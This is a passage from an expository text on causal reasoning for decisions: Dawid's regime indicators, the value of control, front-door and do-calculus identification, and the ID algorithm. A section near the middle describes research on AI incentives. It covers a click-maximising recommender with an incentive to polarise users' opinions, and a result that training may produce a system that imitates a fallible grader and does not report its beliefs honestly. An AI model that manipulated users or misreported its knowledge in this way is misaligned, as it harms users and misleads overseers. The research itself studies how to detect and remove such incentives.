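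Pearl's structural equations require the noise terms to be independent of one another, but canonical form allows them to be dependent. In the physician's problem with the gene included, canonical form needs 13 probabilities and the structural equations need 31.

### When is an intervention atomic?

Pearl's calculus starts from interventions that set one variable and affect everything else only through that variable. Heckerman and Shachter call these atomic interventions, and object to treating the idea as basic. Suppose we want to know how feeling wealthy affects happiness, so we give a person a large sum of money and tell them it is stolen. If the person doesn't care where the money came from, this is an atomic intervention on wealth. Most people would care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly. We can't decide whether the intervention is atomic without already knowing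 whether it is a direct cause of happiness.

A physician who slips a drug into a patient's food intervenes only on whether the patient has taken it, provided that the drug has no placebo effect. If the drug works only as a placebo, giving it secretly removes the benefit, so the act also affects the cure other than through whether the patient has taken the drug. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a software upgrade that fixes known bugs and introduces new ones. An analyst who models the upgrade as an atomic intervention on the known bugs will overestimate the quality of the upgraded system.

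Heckerman and Shachter call a decision an atomic intervention on $x$ if it has an idle option and an option for setting each value of $x$, if $x is responsive to the decision, and if every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by $x$. An analyst can check this definition one variable at a time, but doing so still requires causal judgement, because whether happiness would stay the same if wealth did is a causal question. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can answer such limited questions easily, and cite their own experience with decision makers.

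### Dawid's regime indicators

Dawid's theory compares probability distributions across regimes, the different ways in which a treatment can come about, and does not use patient types. His overview *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) presents this approach as simpler than those that introduce potential responses or deterministic functions. The regime indicator $F_T$ equals 1 if someone imposes the drug, 0 if someone withholds it, and $\emptyset$ if the usual process decides. Like a decision node, it has no probability distribution. Pearl's "idle" node has the same values, and Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering the device.

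The simplest assumption that would let a decision maker use observational data directly is

$$Y \perp F_T \mid T$$

which means that, once one knows which treatment $T$ the patient received, the distribution of the outcome $Y$ doesn't depend on whether the treatment arose naturally or by intervention. Ordinary conditional independence applies only to random variables. Dawid's extended conditional independence also allows variables without distributions, and it permits much the same algebra if one takes care. In a graph, the assumption appears as a missing arrow from $F_T$ to $Y$.

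The causal content of Dawid's graphs consists entirely of such independence statements, so he warns against inferring anything more from the direction of an arrow. An arrow from $Z$ to $X$ is compatible with $Z$ causing $X$, but also with the two merely sharing a common cause.

To explain when the assumption holds, he separates intention to treat from intervention to treat. Let $T^*$ be the treatment that the usual process selects for a patient. Without intervention the patient receives $T^*$, but someone could still step in and impose the other treatment. In the clinic, $T^*$ is what the doctors would choose. The figures from the first section give these recovery rates:

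| | Doctors would treat | Doctors would not treat | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone imposes the drug | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Someone withholds the drug | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The decision maker needs the values in the last column, but the clinic's records can supply only 0.56 and 0.70, because the doctors always carried out their own choices.

Two of Dawid's assumptions connect the regimes. One is that intervening has no effect on $T^*$, because the selection comes first. The other, distributional consistency, is that imposing a treatment on patients who were going to receive it anyway leaves the distribution of their outcomes unchanged. These are not enough to recover the last column. For that he adds ignorability:

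$$Y \perp T^* \mid F_T=t$$

Under ignorability, the two groups of patients would have the same recovery rate if they all received the same treatment. Ignorability fails here, since the rates are 0.56 and 0.74. The clinic could not test ignorability with its records, because every patient in them received the selected treatment. Dawid thinks the most convincing reason to assume ignorability is knowing that a randomising device assigned the treatments.

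### A response from potential outcomes

Thomas Richardson and James Robins, in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, welcome the addition of $T^*$, which Dawid's earlier theory lacked. They argue that without $T^*$ the theory cannot distinguish a real absence of confounding from a coincidence. They imagine a manufacturer whose observational study finds lower cholesterol among people who take its supplement. The manufacturer hires a contractor to run a randomised trial and makes clear that future business depends on confirming the result. The contractor tampers with the measuring software until the trial agrees with the study.

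The distributions now match across regimes, so $Y \perp F_T \mid T$ holds, even though the first study was confounded and the second was rigged. With $T^*$ in the model, one can also ask whether, in the trial, cholesterol differs between people who would have chosen the supplement anyway and those who would not. It will if the first study was confounded. Richardson and Robins say they are criticizing what the theory can express, not claiming that someone unaware of the fraud would draw the wrong conclusion.

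Richardson and Robins also criticise the way Dawid uses $T^*$. His graphs have three nodes for one treatment: the selected treatment $T^*$, the regime indicator and the treatment received. The first two determine the third, which makes it hard to see how much each independence statement assumes. It also means that d-separation no longer finds every independence that the graph implies. Some independences that appear in the graph once someone intervenes don't follow from Dawid's stated conditions. One step in his proofs also treats the regime indicators as independent of one another. Richardson and Robins give a counterexample to that step, but show that his conclusions still hold because an analyst can normally set each indicator freely.

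Their remedy is to remove the treatment received and keep $T^*$, whereas Dawid ultimately removes $T^*$. The resulting graph has the same structure as their own single-world intervention graphs, which split a treatment node into the value that would have arisen naturally, which keeps the incoming arrows, and the imposed value, which keeps the outgoing ones.

A philosophical disagreement remains over whether one patient can have two coexisting outcomes, one for each treatment. Dawid regards this idea as problematic and unnecessary. Richardson and Robins reply that he already treats $T^*$ as a fact about the patient, settled before anyone decides whether to intervene. If $T^*$ is the same under both regimes, they find it hard to see why the outcomes under both shouldn't also belong to one patient.

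Both sides agree, against Pearl, that the independence of the noise terms in his structural models can't be tested. Richardson and Robins add that most purposes don't require this independence.

### Should causal structure constrain utilities?

Utilities usually escape this kind of scrutiny, because standard theory lets the decision maker care about any combination of things. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that her causal beliefs should often limit which combinations matter. He defines the conditional value of $x$ given $y$ as what $x$ adds once $y$ is in place:

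$$u(x \mid y)=u(x,y)-u(y)$$

Under his condition, once a variable's direct effects are given, its conditional value does not depend on any other variable except possibly its direct or indirect causes. He also requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables, which he calls value sufficiency.

In his main example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. Suppose the drug's price and inconvenience are worth $-5$. Once the doctor takes as given whether the patient gets relief and whether she has a reaction, the antibiotic should add $-5$ with or without the risk factor. If researchers then discover that the risk factor doesn't cause the reaction or anything else the drug affects, the risk factor should no longer matter to the drug's value.

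The analyst can also use the condition to draw utility nodes. For each variable that has some value of its own, she adds a utility node with arcs from that variable and its direct effects, and then sums the nodes' utilities. When the causal graph changes, she has to assess only the new variables and those whose direct effects have changed.

Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions, one of which is that the value of an intervention depends only on its causal effects. People who care about more than effects can reject that assumption. It is also unclear how many preferences the condition rules out, because adding a variable to the graph can make an excluded preference permissible. Suppose a collector values two paintings more as a pair than separately. If the paintings have no common effect in the graph, the condition rules out this preference. If she adds a variable for how the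 room looks with both paintings in it, the preference is allowed.

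## What is it worth to observe a variable or to control it?

An analyst can also use an influence diagram to value a change to the decision problem. She solves the diagram with and without the change and compares the two expected utilities. If utility is measured in money and the decision maker is risk-neutral, the difference is the most they should pay for the change.

Shachter and Heckerman define four such quantities for a chance variable. The value of clairvoyance is what the decision maker should pay to learn the variable's value before she decides. The value of do is what she should pay a hypothetical wizard to set the variable to whichever value suits her best. The value of control is what she should pay to choose how the variable depends on its parents. The value of revelation, which Ronald Howard suggested, is how much better off she is if she observes that the variable has taken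 the value she most wanted. It isn't really a price, because she can't buy a favorable observation.

Before the clinic had a severity test, its best option was to treat everyone, which gave an expected utility of 60. A clairvoyant who reported each patient's severity would let the doctor treat only the severe patients. Utility is 45 for a severe patient with the drug and 80 for a mild patient without it, so the average would be 62.5 and clairvoyance is worth 2.5. No severity test can be worth more than that, and the clinic's imperfect test was worth 1.25. A wizard who made every patient mild would raise expected utility from 60 to 80, so the value of do is 20.

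Revelation that a patient's case is mild is also worth 20 here, because it raises expected utility from 60 to 80. Learning that the case is severe lowers expected utility from 60 to 45. The value of clairvoyance is the average of these two changes, $0.5\times 20+0.5\times(-15)=2.5$.

### Why control differs from do

The do intervention cuts the arcs into a variable, whereas control keeps them and replaces the function that connects the parents to the variable. In the terms of the previous section, control is an atomic intervention on the mapping variable.

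The difference matters for the clinic's test result, which has severity as a parent. With the test, the clinic's expected utility is 61.25. A wizard who forced every result to be negative would make no patient healthier and would make the test uninformative. The doctor would go back to treating everyone, which has an expected utility of 60, so she should pay nothing for this intervention. Control would let her choose how the result depends on severity. She would choose a test that is always right, which is as good as clairvoyance about severity and raises expected utility to 62.5. Revelation is worth much more than either, because a negative result that arises naturally is evidence that the patient's illness is mild.

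| | Severity, in the clinic without a test | Test result, in the clinic with one |
|---|---|---|
| Value of clairvoyance | 2.5 | 0, since the doctor sees it anyway |
| Value of do | 20 | 0 |
| Value of control | 20 | 1.25 |
| Value of revelation | 20 | 13.19 |

The values of do, control and revelation are equal when the variable has no parents, as with severity, or when it d-separates its parents from the utility. In one of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, exposure to a disease affects health only through infection, so the three values are equal for infection even though it has a parent. The values differ for income tax, because income affects disposable income directly as well as through the tax. Someone who can choose to pay no tax keeps all her income, but if she instead learns that she will pay no tax, she has quite possibly lost her job.

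The value of control can be much harder to calculate than the value of do. If a variable has $c$ possible values and its parents have $k$ combinations of values, the wizard has $c^k$ functions to choose from.

### The monkey's paw

The value of do assumes an atomic intervention, one without side effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the danger of this assumption with W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. The man's happiness depends on his wealth and on his family's safety. He thought he was setting only his wealth, and the value of do would measure what that wish was worth to him. His actual wish also affected his family's safety, so calculating its value requires a diagram with an extra arc for that effect.

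The same thing could happen in the clinic. Suppose the only procedure that makes every patient's illness mild also does lasting harm that lowers utility by 25 units. Expected utility would then be $80-25=55$, which is worse than treating everyone with the drug, although the value of do for severity is still 20.

Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, treat both observing and controlling a variable as interventions that change the structure of a decision problem. They regard "purity", the absence of side effects, as an idealisation, and use a separate property, "quality", to model interventions that work imperfectly.

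### What the graph can rule out

For diagrams with a single decision $D$, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives criteria that show from the graph alone whether observing or controlling a variable could be worth anything. An analyst can therefore use them before she has any numbers.

Their criterion for the value of information, which is the value of clairvoyance under another name, applies to any variable $X$ that is not a descendant of the decision. Observing $X$ can have positive value if and only if

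$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (Pa^D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\}$$

Here $U^D$ stands for the utility nodes downstream of the decision, $Pa^D$ stands for the decision's parents, and the struck-out symbol means "is not d-separated from". This means $X$ must be able to provide evidence about a utility that the decision affects, even to someone who knows the act and everything else the decision maker will observe.

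If the decision maker already observes a variable that fails this test, the variable's informational arc is non-requisite. Removing all such arcs gives the "minimal reduction" of the diagram. Controlling a variable can have positive value if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to a utility node.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on the user's tracker. The system observes the step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. Given the step count, the estimate adds no evidence about fitness, so its arc into the decision is non-requisite. Once the analyst removes that arc, no directed path leads from the estimate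 to fitness, so improving the estimate has no value. Better tracker firmware could be valuable, because it would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation.

A variable can be worth observing but not controlling, or the reverse. For example, dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them some other way does not improve fitness. Conversely, if the system has exact information about how a fitness tracker's firmware works, learning about the firmware's designer is of no further use, but a more skilful designer might have produced a better tracker.

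### Why the criteria work

The criteria are sound, meaning that a variable that fails one has zero value of that kind, whatever numbers the analyst enters. If $X$ is d-separated from the relevant utilities, each act has the same expected utility for every value of $X$, so the decision maker loses nothing by ignoring it. For control, some optimal policy ignores every non-requisite observation. Under that policy, changing the mechanism of $X$ can affect utility only along a directed path in the minimal reduction.

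Applying the criterion to several observations at once does not discard useful information. Suppose the doctor receives two identical reports of one test result. Either report adds nothing once she has the other, but discarding both would lose the information. The criterion keeps both arcs because each report still has an open path to utility through the result itself.

The criteria are also complete, meaning that if a variable passes, some choice of numbers gives it positive value. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such numbers for any graph. In the simplest case, $X$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, the decision maker sets $D$ to $1$ or $-1$, and utility is $X\times D$. If she sees $X$, she can match it and always get 1, but otherwise she gets 0 on average. On longer paths, most variables copy the value before them. Each collider is the product of the two signs that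 meet there, so the decision maker can multiply the values she observes to work out which sign to match. The construction for control gives $X$ a default value of 0, which either passes directly to the utility or erases a signal the decision maker needs. Changing $X$ to 1 raises the best expected utility from 0 to 1.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a positive value in a particular problem. If the clinic's drug raised the recovery rate by 0.2 for severe and mild patients alike, severity would still pass, but the doctor would treat all patients whether or not she knew how severe their illness was.

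The information criterion applies to any influence diagram, but the control criterion requires every arrow to be causal. Reversing the arc between severity and test result left the clinic's expected utility unchanged. But the reversed diagram has a directed path from the test result through severity to recovery, so an analyst who used it to value control of the result would wrongly conclude that forcing a negative result makes most cases mild. *Agent Incentives* points out that Heckerman and Shachter's conditions for a causal influence diagram allow such errors, because they restrict only what happens downstream of the decisions. The conditions rule out these errors if the diagram includes an explicit decision to intervene on each variable.

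### Predicting what a trained system will influence

Everitt and colleagues also use these diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems by finding out which variables a system has an incentive to influence. The decision node is the system's output, and the utility node is the objective that its developers train it to maximise.

Value of control is too broad for this purpose. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, note that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no means of bringing that about. They propose a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* calls an instrumental control incentive. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take under act $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took that value while the system's act had all its other effects as usual. The system has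 an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given its observations $pa^D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some act $d$ such that

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa^D]\neq E_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa^D]$$

This compares what the system gets with what it would get if only its influence through $X$ were different. A graph allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

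One example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose an ordinary feed leaves the user moderate, an inflammatory feed polarises her, and her click rates are:

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 0.4 | 0.5 |
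| Inflammatory feed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The inflammatory feed is optimal, with a click rate of 0.7 compared with 0.4 for the ordinary feed. If the user saw the inflammatory feed but held the opinions that the ordinary feed would have left her with, the click rate would fall to 0.3, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. If the feed could not change her opinions, the system would choose the ordinary feed. In the paper's diagram, the user's original opinions also influence her clicks, but the system has no such incentive on them because its choice of posts cannot affect them.

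The developers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This would remove the path from her changed opinions to the utility, and the system would choose the ordinary feed. The problem could return if the model was trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. Even without an incentive to change people's opinions, the system may do so as a side effect.

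Another way to remove an incentive is to separate the occasions when a system can influence something from those when it would gain by doing so. Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors who trust the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded if it is right. In both cases, no causal path runs from the answer through the world to the reward.

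A related question for fairness is which variables an optimal system must respond to. In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects grades. Every optimal predictor may therefore respond to race, even though race doesn't improve the prediction once the school is known. Removing the school from the inputs removes this "response incentive". But race then becomes useful for predicting grades, so any other input that correlated with race could improve the predictions.

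### When the diagram has the wrong objective

All these predictions assume that the analyst knows the causal graph. The graph is usually easier to determine for an artificial system, because its designers choose its inputs and objective. The graphical criteria show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are. They also apply to optimal policies, so their predictions may be wrong if training produces a poor policy or a system that pursues a different objective.

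The last possibility is central to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses causal influence diagrams to study how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about variables the developers cannot observe. These variables have no arrow to the utility node, because developers cannot base rewards directly on what they cannot observe.

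In one example, a system labels computer code as correct or incorrect and a human engineer grades the labels. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss subtler bugs in other code. The system then earns the same reward in every training case whether it gives the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Friedl and colleagues prove that any training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training may produce an agent that imitates the engineer instead of an honest one.

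The main argument uses the diagrams to represent objectives and changes in the environment, and does not rely on the graphical criteria for incentives. The argument still matters for incentive analysis, because if a system has learned to match the engineer, an analyst who draws a utility node for correct labels could misread the system's incentives.

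## When can the effect of an act be computed from observational data?

The clinic's analyst could work out that 65% of patients would recover with the drug and 55% without it, because the records included each patient's severity. If nobody had recorded severity, the records would show only that half of the patients received the drug, and that 56% of those patients recovered, compared with 70% of the others.

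At least two models fit these records. In the first, severity affects both treatment and recovery, as before, and the interventional recovery rates are 0.65 with the drug and 0.55 without it. In the second, severity has no influence on recovery, and the drug lowers the recovery rate from 0.70 to 0.56. The clinic should prescribe the drug if the first model is correct and withhold it if the second is. Both models are compatible with the same graph, since an arrow permits an influence but doesn't require one, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help the analyst choose between them.

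An effect is identifiable when this cannot happen. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, call the effect of $X$ on $Y$ identifiable from a graph if, for every pair of models $M_1$ and $M_2$ with that graph,

$$P^{M_1}(v)=P^{M_2}(v)>0\ \Rightarrow\ P^{M_1}(y\mid do(x))=P^{M_2}(y\mid do(x))$$

where $v$ stands for the values of all the observed variables. One pair of models that disagree is enough to show that an effect is not identifiable. The condition that every combination of values has positive probability matters too. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, even complete records would contain no information about how severe patients fare without the drug.

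### The back-door criterion

A back-door path from $X$ to $Y$ is a path that starts with an arrow into $X$. In the clinic example, the only back-door path is treatment ← severity → recovery. An open back-door path makes the act evidence about the outcome even if the act has no effect on the outcome.

Pearl's back-door criterion, which Wu and Robeva (2026) restate in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, requires a set of variables $Z$ that blocks every back-door path from $X$ to $Y$ and contains no descendant of $X$. Given such a set, the adjustment formula holds:

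$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Among patients with the same $z$, no back-door association remains, so observing $x$ and setting it give the same distribution of outcomes. Setting $X$ also leaves the distribution of $Z$ unchanged, because $X$ affects only its descendants and $Z$ is not one of them. This calculation, with severity as $Z$, gave 0.65 and 0.55 for the clinic.

The analyst doesn't always have to measure the confounder. Suppose the doctors never saw severity and chose treatments only from the severity test. The back-door path then runs from treatment through the test result to severity and then to recovery, and conditioning on the test result blocks it. About 55.5% of treated patients with a positive result would recover, and 76.7% of treated patients with a negative one. Since 55% of all patients test positive, the weighted average is again 0.65.

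### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Adding variables to $Z$ can make the estimate worse. In the first section's alternative clinic, where the drug made patients sicker before the doctors recorded severity, the correct recovery rates were 0.56 with the drug and 0.70 without. An analyst who adjusted for severity would get 0.65 and 0.55 and recommend a harmful drug. Adjustment compares treated and untreated patients who ended up equally ill, so it leaves out the harm the drug does by making patients sicker.

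Adjusting for a collider causes a different error. Wu and Robeva give an example in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins and a third variable $Z$ equals 0, 1, $X$ or $Y$, each with probability one quarter. They use it to show how another formula fails, but it also shows how adjustment can fail. Setting $X$ has no effect on $Y$, so the probability that $Y=0$ is one half for either act. Adjusting for $Z$ instead gives $7/15$ when $X=0$ and $8/15$ when $X=1$. These differ because $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$.

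In that example $Z$ is also a descendant of the act, but adjusting for a collider can bias the estimate even if the collider comes before the act. Suppose that income affects who gets a drug, an inherited condition affects recovery, and both affect whether a patient had a check-up last year. The check-up is a collider, so it blocks the path through income and the condition unless we adjust for it. Adjusting for it opens the path, so it is not always safe to adjust for everything measured before treatment.

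The back-door criterion is sufficient for the adjustment formula but slightly too strict. Shpitser found the exact condition, which is that $Z$ must block every path from $X$ to $Y$ except the directed ones, and must not contain any variable that lies after $X$ on a directed path to $Y$, or any descendant of such a variable. This condition allows an analyst to adjust for a drug's side effect, even though it is a descendant of the act, if it is connected with recovery only through the drug.

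### The front-door criterion

Sometimes the data contain no suitable $Z$ but do record the mechanism by which the act works. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) repeats the standard example of smoking. Some unmeasured trait may affect both smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar deposits in the lungs, measurements of tar can replace measurements of the trait.

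A set of variables $M$ satisfies Pearl's front-door criterion if:

1. $M$ intercepts every directed path from $X$ to $Y$.
2. No open back-door path leads from $X$ to $M$.
3. $X$ blocks every back-door path from $M$ to $Y$.

The derivation splits the effect in two. By the second condition, the act's effect on the mediator is what the records show: $P(m\mid do(x))=P(m\mid x)$. By the third, the analyst can find the mediator's effect on the outcome by adjusting for the act:

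$$P(y\mid do(m))=\sum_{x'}P(y\mid m,x')\,P(x')$$

Since the act matters to the outcome only through the mediator, the two effects combine into

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_m P(m\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid m,x')\,P(x')$$

The symbol $x'$ ranges over all the acts people took, not only the one under consideration.

Suppose that the clinic also prescribes a second drug, again mostly to severe patients, and again has no record of severity. The drug works only by raising the level of a protein in the blood, and severity doesn't affect that level directly. Half of the patients take the drug. The level is high in 90% of those who take it and 10% of those who don't. Recovery rates are:

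| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| High protein level | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Low protein level | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Simple conditioning gives $0.9\times 0.4+0.1\times 0.2=0.38$ for patients who took the drug and $0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.6=0.62$ for those who didn't. For the front-door calculation, the analyst first averages each row of the table over the half who took the drug and the half who didn't. Setting the level high gives a recovery rate of 0.6, and setting it low gives 0.4. Then

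$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{drug}))=0.9\times 0.6+0.1\times 0.4=0.58$$

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{no drug}))=0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.4=0.42$$

If recovery is worth 100 and the drug costs 5, the causal expected utility is 53 with the drug and 42 without it. Conditioning would have given 33 with the drug and 62 without it.

There have been few real applications because the three conditions are hard to meet. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* mentions a study of stroke patients in which nobody had recorded how staff decided whether to wait for a mobile stroke unit. The researchers used the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator. Another study traced the effect of chronic pain on mortality through opioid prescriptions, but pain could plausibly affect mortality in other ways. In that case, under a further assumption,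 the formula still measures the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, but a decision maker usually needs the whole effect.

Recent work relaxes the conditions. Wu and Robeva prove that the formula holds whenever there is no open back-door path from $X$ to $M$ and, after conditioning on $M$, no open path from $X$ to $Y$ that starts with an arrow out of $X$. For instance, two variables in $M$ that both affect the outcome may share a hidden cause, which Pearl's third condition forbids. Only the requirement about paths out of $X$ is necessary, so an exact criterion is still missing. In *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026) also allow hidden confounders of the mediator, provided that the data include informative proxies for them. Their result would cover the clinic's second drug even if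 severe illness itself changed the protein level, provided the clinic had good enough indirect measures of severity.

### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door and front-door formulas follow from a small set of rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule permits one change to an expression if a d-separation holds in an altered graph. Let $G_{\overline{X}}$ be the graph without the arrows into $X$, and $G_{\underline{Z}}$ the graph without the arrows out of $Z$.

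Rule 1 lets the analyst drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome after the intervention:

$$P(y\mid do(x),z,w)=P(y\mid do(x),w)\quad\text{if } Y\perp Z\mid X,W\text{ in }G_{\overline{X}}$$

Rule 2 lets her exchange an action for an observation if no open back-door path connects them to the outcome:

$$P(y\mid do(x),do(z),w)=P(y\mid do(x),z,w)\quad\text{if } Y\perp Z\mid X,W\text{ in }G_{\overline{X}\,\underline{Z}}$$

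Rule 3 lets her drop an action that has no effect on the outcome:

$$P(y\mid do(x),do(z),w)=P(y\mid do(x),w)\quad\text{if } Y\perp Z\mid X,W\text{ in }G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}$$

Here $Z(W)$ contains the members of $Z$ that are not ancestors of any member of $W$ in $G_{\overline{X}}$. Ancestors of $W$ are excluded because $W$ may be an effect of them. Observing $W$ then gives information about their causes if they arose naturally, but not if somebody set them.

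In the front-door derivation, rule 2 turns $P(m\mid do(x))$ into $P(m\mid x)$. It also turns $P(y\mid do(x),m)$ into $P(y\mid do(x),do(m))$, and rule 3 then removes $do(x)$. Huang and Valtorta show that rule 1 is redundant, because whenever it applies, rule 2 can change the observation into an action and rule 3 can then delete the action.

### The ID algorithm

An analyst using the rules has to guess which one to apply next, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the effect is unidentifiable. The ID algorithm, which Shpitser and Pearl developed from earlier work by Jin Tian, removes the guesswork. Its input is a graph in which a double-headed arc $X\leftrightarrow Y$ stands for a hidden common cause. A confounded component is a maximal set of variables in which any two are connected by a path of double-headed arcs. In the front-door graph, the act and the outcome form one component and the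 mediator forms another.

Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, presents a modern version. The analyst lists the variables that can reach the outcome along directed paths that avoid the act, including the outcome itself. She divides this list into confounded components $D_1,\dots,D_k$, using only the arcs among its members. The effect is then a sum of products with one factor per component:

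$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum\prod_{i}P(d_i\mid do(s_i))$$

where $s_i$ gives the values of the component's parents outside it, and the sum runs over every listed variable except $Y$.

To compute each factor, the analyst "fixes" all the variables outside the component, one at a time. A variable can be fixed if none of its descendants is in its confounded component. Fixing it means dividing the current distribution by the variable's probability given its non-descendants and removing every arc that points into it. Removing arcs never prevents another variable from being fixed, so the search never has to backtrack.

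In the front-door graph, the components to compute are $\{M\}$ and $\{Y\}$. The act $X$ can't be fixed first, because $Y$ is its descendant and shares a hidden cause with it. The analyst therefore fixes $Y$ and then $X$ to get the factor for $M$, which is $P(m\mid x)$. To get the factor for $Y$, she fixes $M$ first. This cuts the path from act to outcome, so she can then fix $X$ and obtain $\sum_{x'}P(y\mid m,x')P(x')$. Their product gives the front-door formula. With the clinic's original drug and no record of severity, treatment leads straight to recovery and shares a hidden cause with it, so the act can't be fixed and the algorithm stops.

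Shpitser also works through a front-door graph with an observed covariate $C$, and obtains

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_{m,c}P(c)\,P(m\mid x,c)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid m,x',c)\,P(x'\mid c)$$

This is the formula of the "conditional front-door criterion", which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The criterion is useful when an observed variable, such as age, affects the act, the mediator and the outcome. *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) applies it to forecasting.

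The algorithm can return formulas that are correct but hard to use. In *Front-Door Reducibility*, Mao and Little (2025) give a graph for which the algorithm's formula integrates over seven variables. When they merge two causes into one "super-node", the ordinary front-door formula gives the same joint effect. They also provide an algorithm that finds such mergers. But a decision maker needs to check what the merged cause contains. In one of their graphs, the method works only after it adds a second variable $U$ to the cause $X$. The formula then predicts the effect of setting both variables, which is little help to someone who controls only $X$.

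### Hedges and completeness

When the ID algorithm fails, the graph contains a hedge, which consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other. Double-headed arcs connect the members of each set. Only the larger set includes the act. Within each set, directed paths lead from every member to the same final variables, and these affect the outcome along paths that avoid the act. In the simplest hedge, the graph has $X\to Y$ and $X\leftrightarrow Y$, the larger set contains the act $X$ and the outcome $Y$, and the smaller set contains only $Y$.

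Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, outline why a hedge prevents an effect from being computed from observational data. In the simplest case, suppose a hidden fair coin determines $X$. In one model, $Y$ is 1 exactly when $X$ differs from the coin, which never happens while the coin determines $X$. In a second model, $Y$ is always 0. Both models have the same observational distribution. But if somebody sets $X$ to 1, $Y$ will be 1 half of the time in the first model and never in the second. Similar pairs of models exist for every hedge.

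Shpitser and Pearl and, independently, Huang and Valtorta proved in 2006 that do-calculus is complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the three rules and ordinary probability calculations will produce a formula for it. The ID algorithm is also complete, so if it fails, no method can compute the effect from the same graph and observational distribution. The analyst must then find more data or defend stronger assumptions.

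One published statement about hedges was wrong. Shpitser and Pearl's criterion required that no hedge exist for the effect in question or for the effect of any subset of the acts on any subset of the outcomes. Shpitser's 2023 note gives a counterexample with two acts, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a further variable $W$. The effect of $A_2$ alone on $Y$ has a hedge, formed by $\{Y,W,A_2\}$ and $\{Y,W\}$, and is not identifiable. The joint effect nevertheless is:

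$$P(y\mid do(a_1,a_2))=\frac{\sum_w P(y,a_2\mid a_1,w)\,P(w)}{\sum_w P(a_2\mid a_1,w)\,P(w)}$$

Setting $A_1$ as well cuts the only path from $W$ to the outcome that does not pass through $A_2$, so $W$ no longer prevents identification. Under the corrected criterion, the analyst checks for a hedge only for the exact effect of interest. The mistake did not affect the ID algorithm or its completeness, but anyone who applied the old criterion by hand could have concluded that an identifiable effect was not identifiable.

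### Effects for a decision rule

A policy that depends on an observation needs more than $P(y\mid do(x))$. A doctor who prescribes according to a test result $z$ must know how patients with that result would respond. For a policy $\pi$ that selects one act for each result,

$$P(y\mid\pi)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(y\mid do(\pi(z)),z)$$

Shpitser and Pearl extend the ID algorithm to these conditional effects. Their procedure, IDC, first uses rule 2 to change as many observations as possible into actions. It then asks the ID algorithm for the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining observations $w$, and divides:

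$$P(y\mid do(x),w)=\frac{P(y,w\mid do(x))}{\sum_{y'}P(y',w\mid do(x))}$$

They prove that if the joint distribution is unidentifiable at this stage, the conditional effect is too. An extra observation can therefore help or hurt identification. It may make the outcome independent of the act, which leaves nothing difficult to compute. Or it may be a collider and make a previously identifiable effect unidentifiable.

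The clinic's severity test shows what happens if an analyst skips this check. Suppose that the doctors saw severity and prescribed as before, but the records contain only test results, treatments and recoveries. Conditioning on the test result doesn't remove the confounding, because among patients with the same result the doctors still treated the sicker ones more often:

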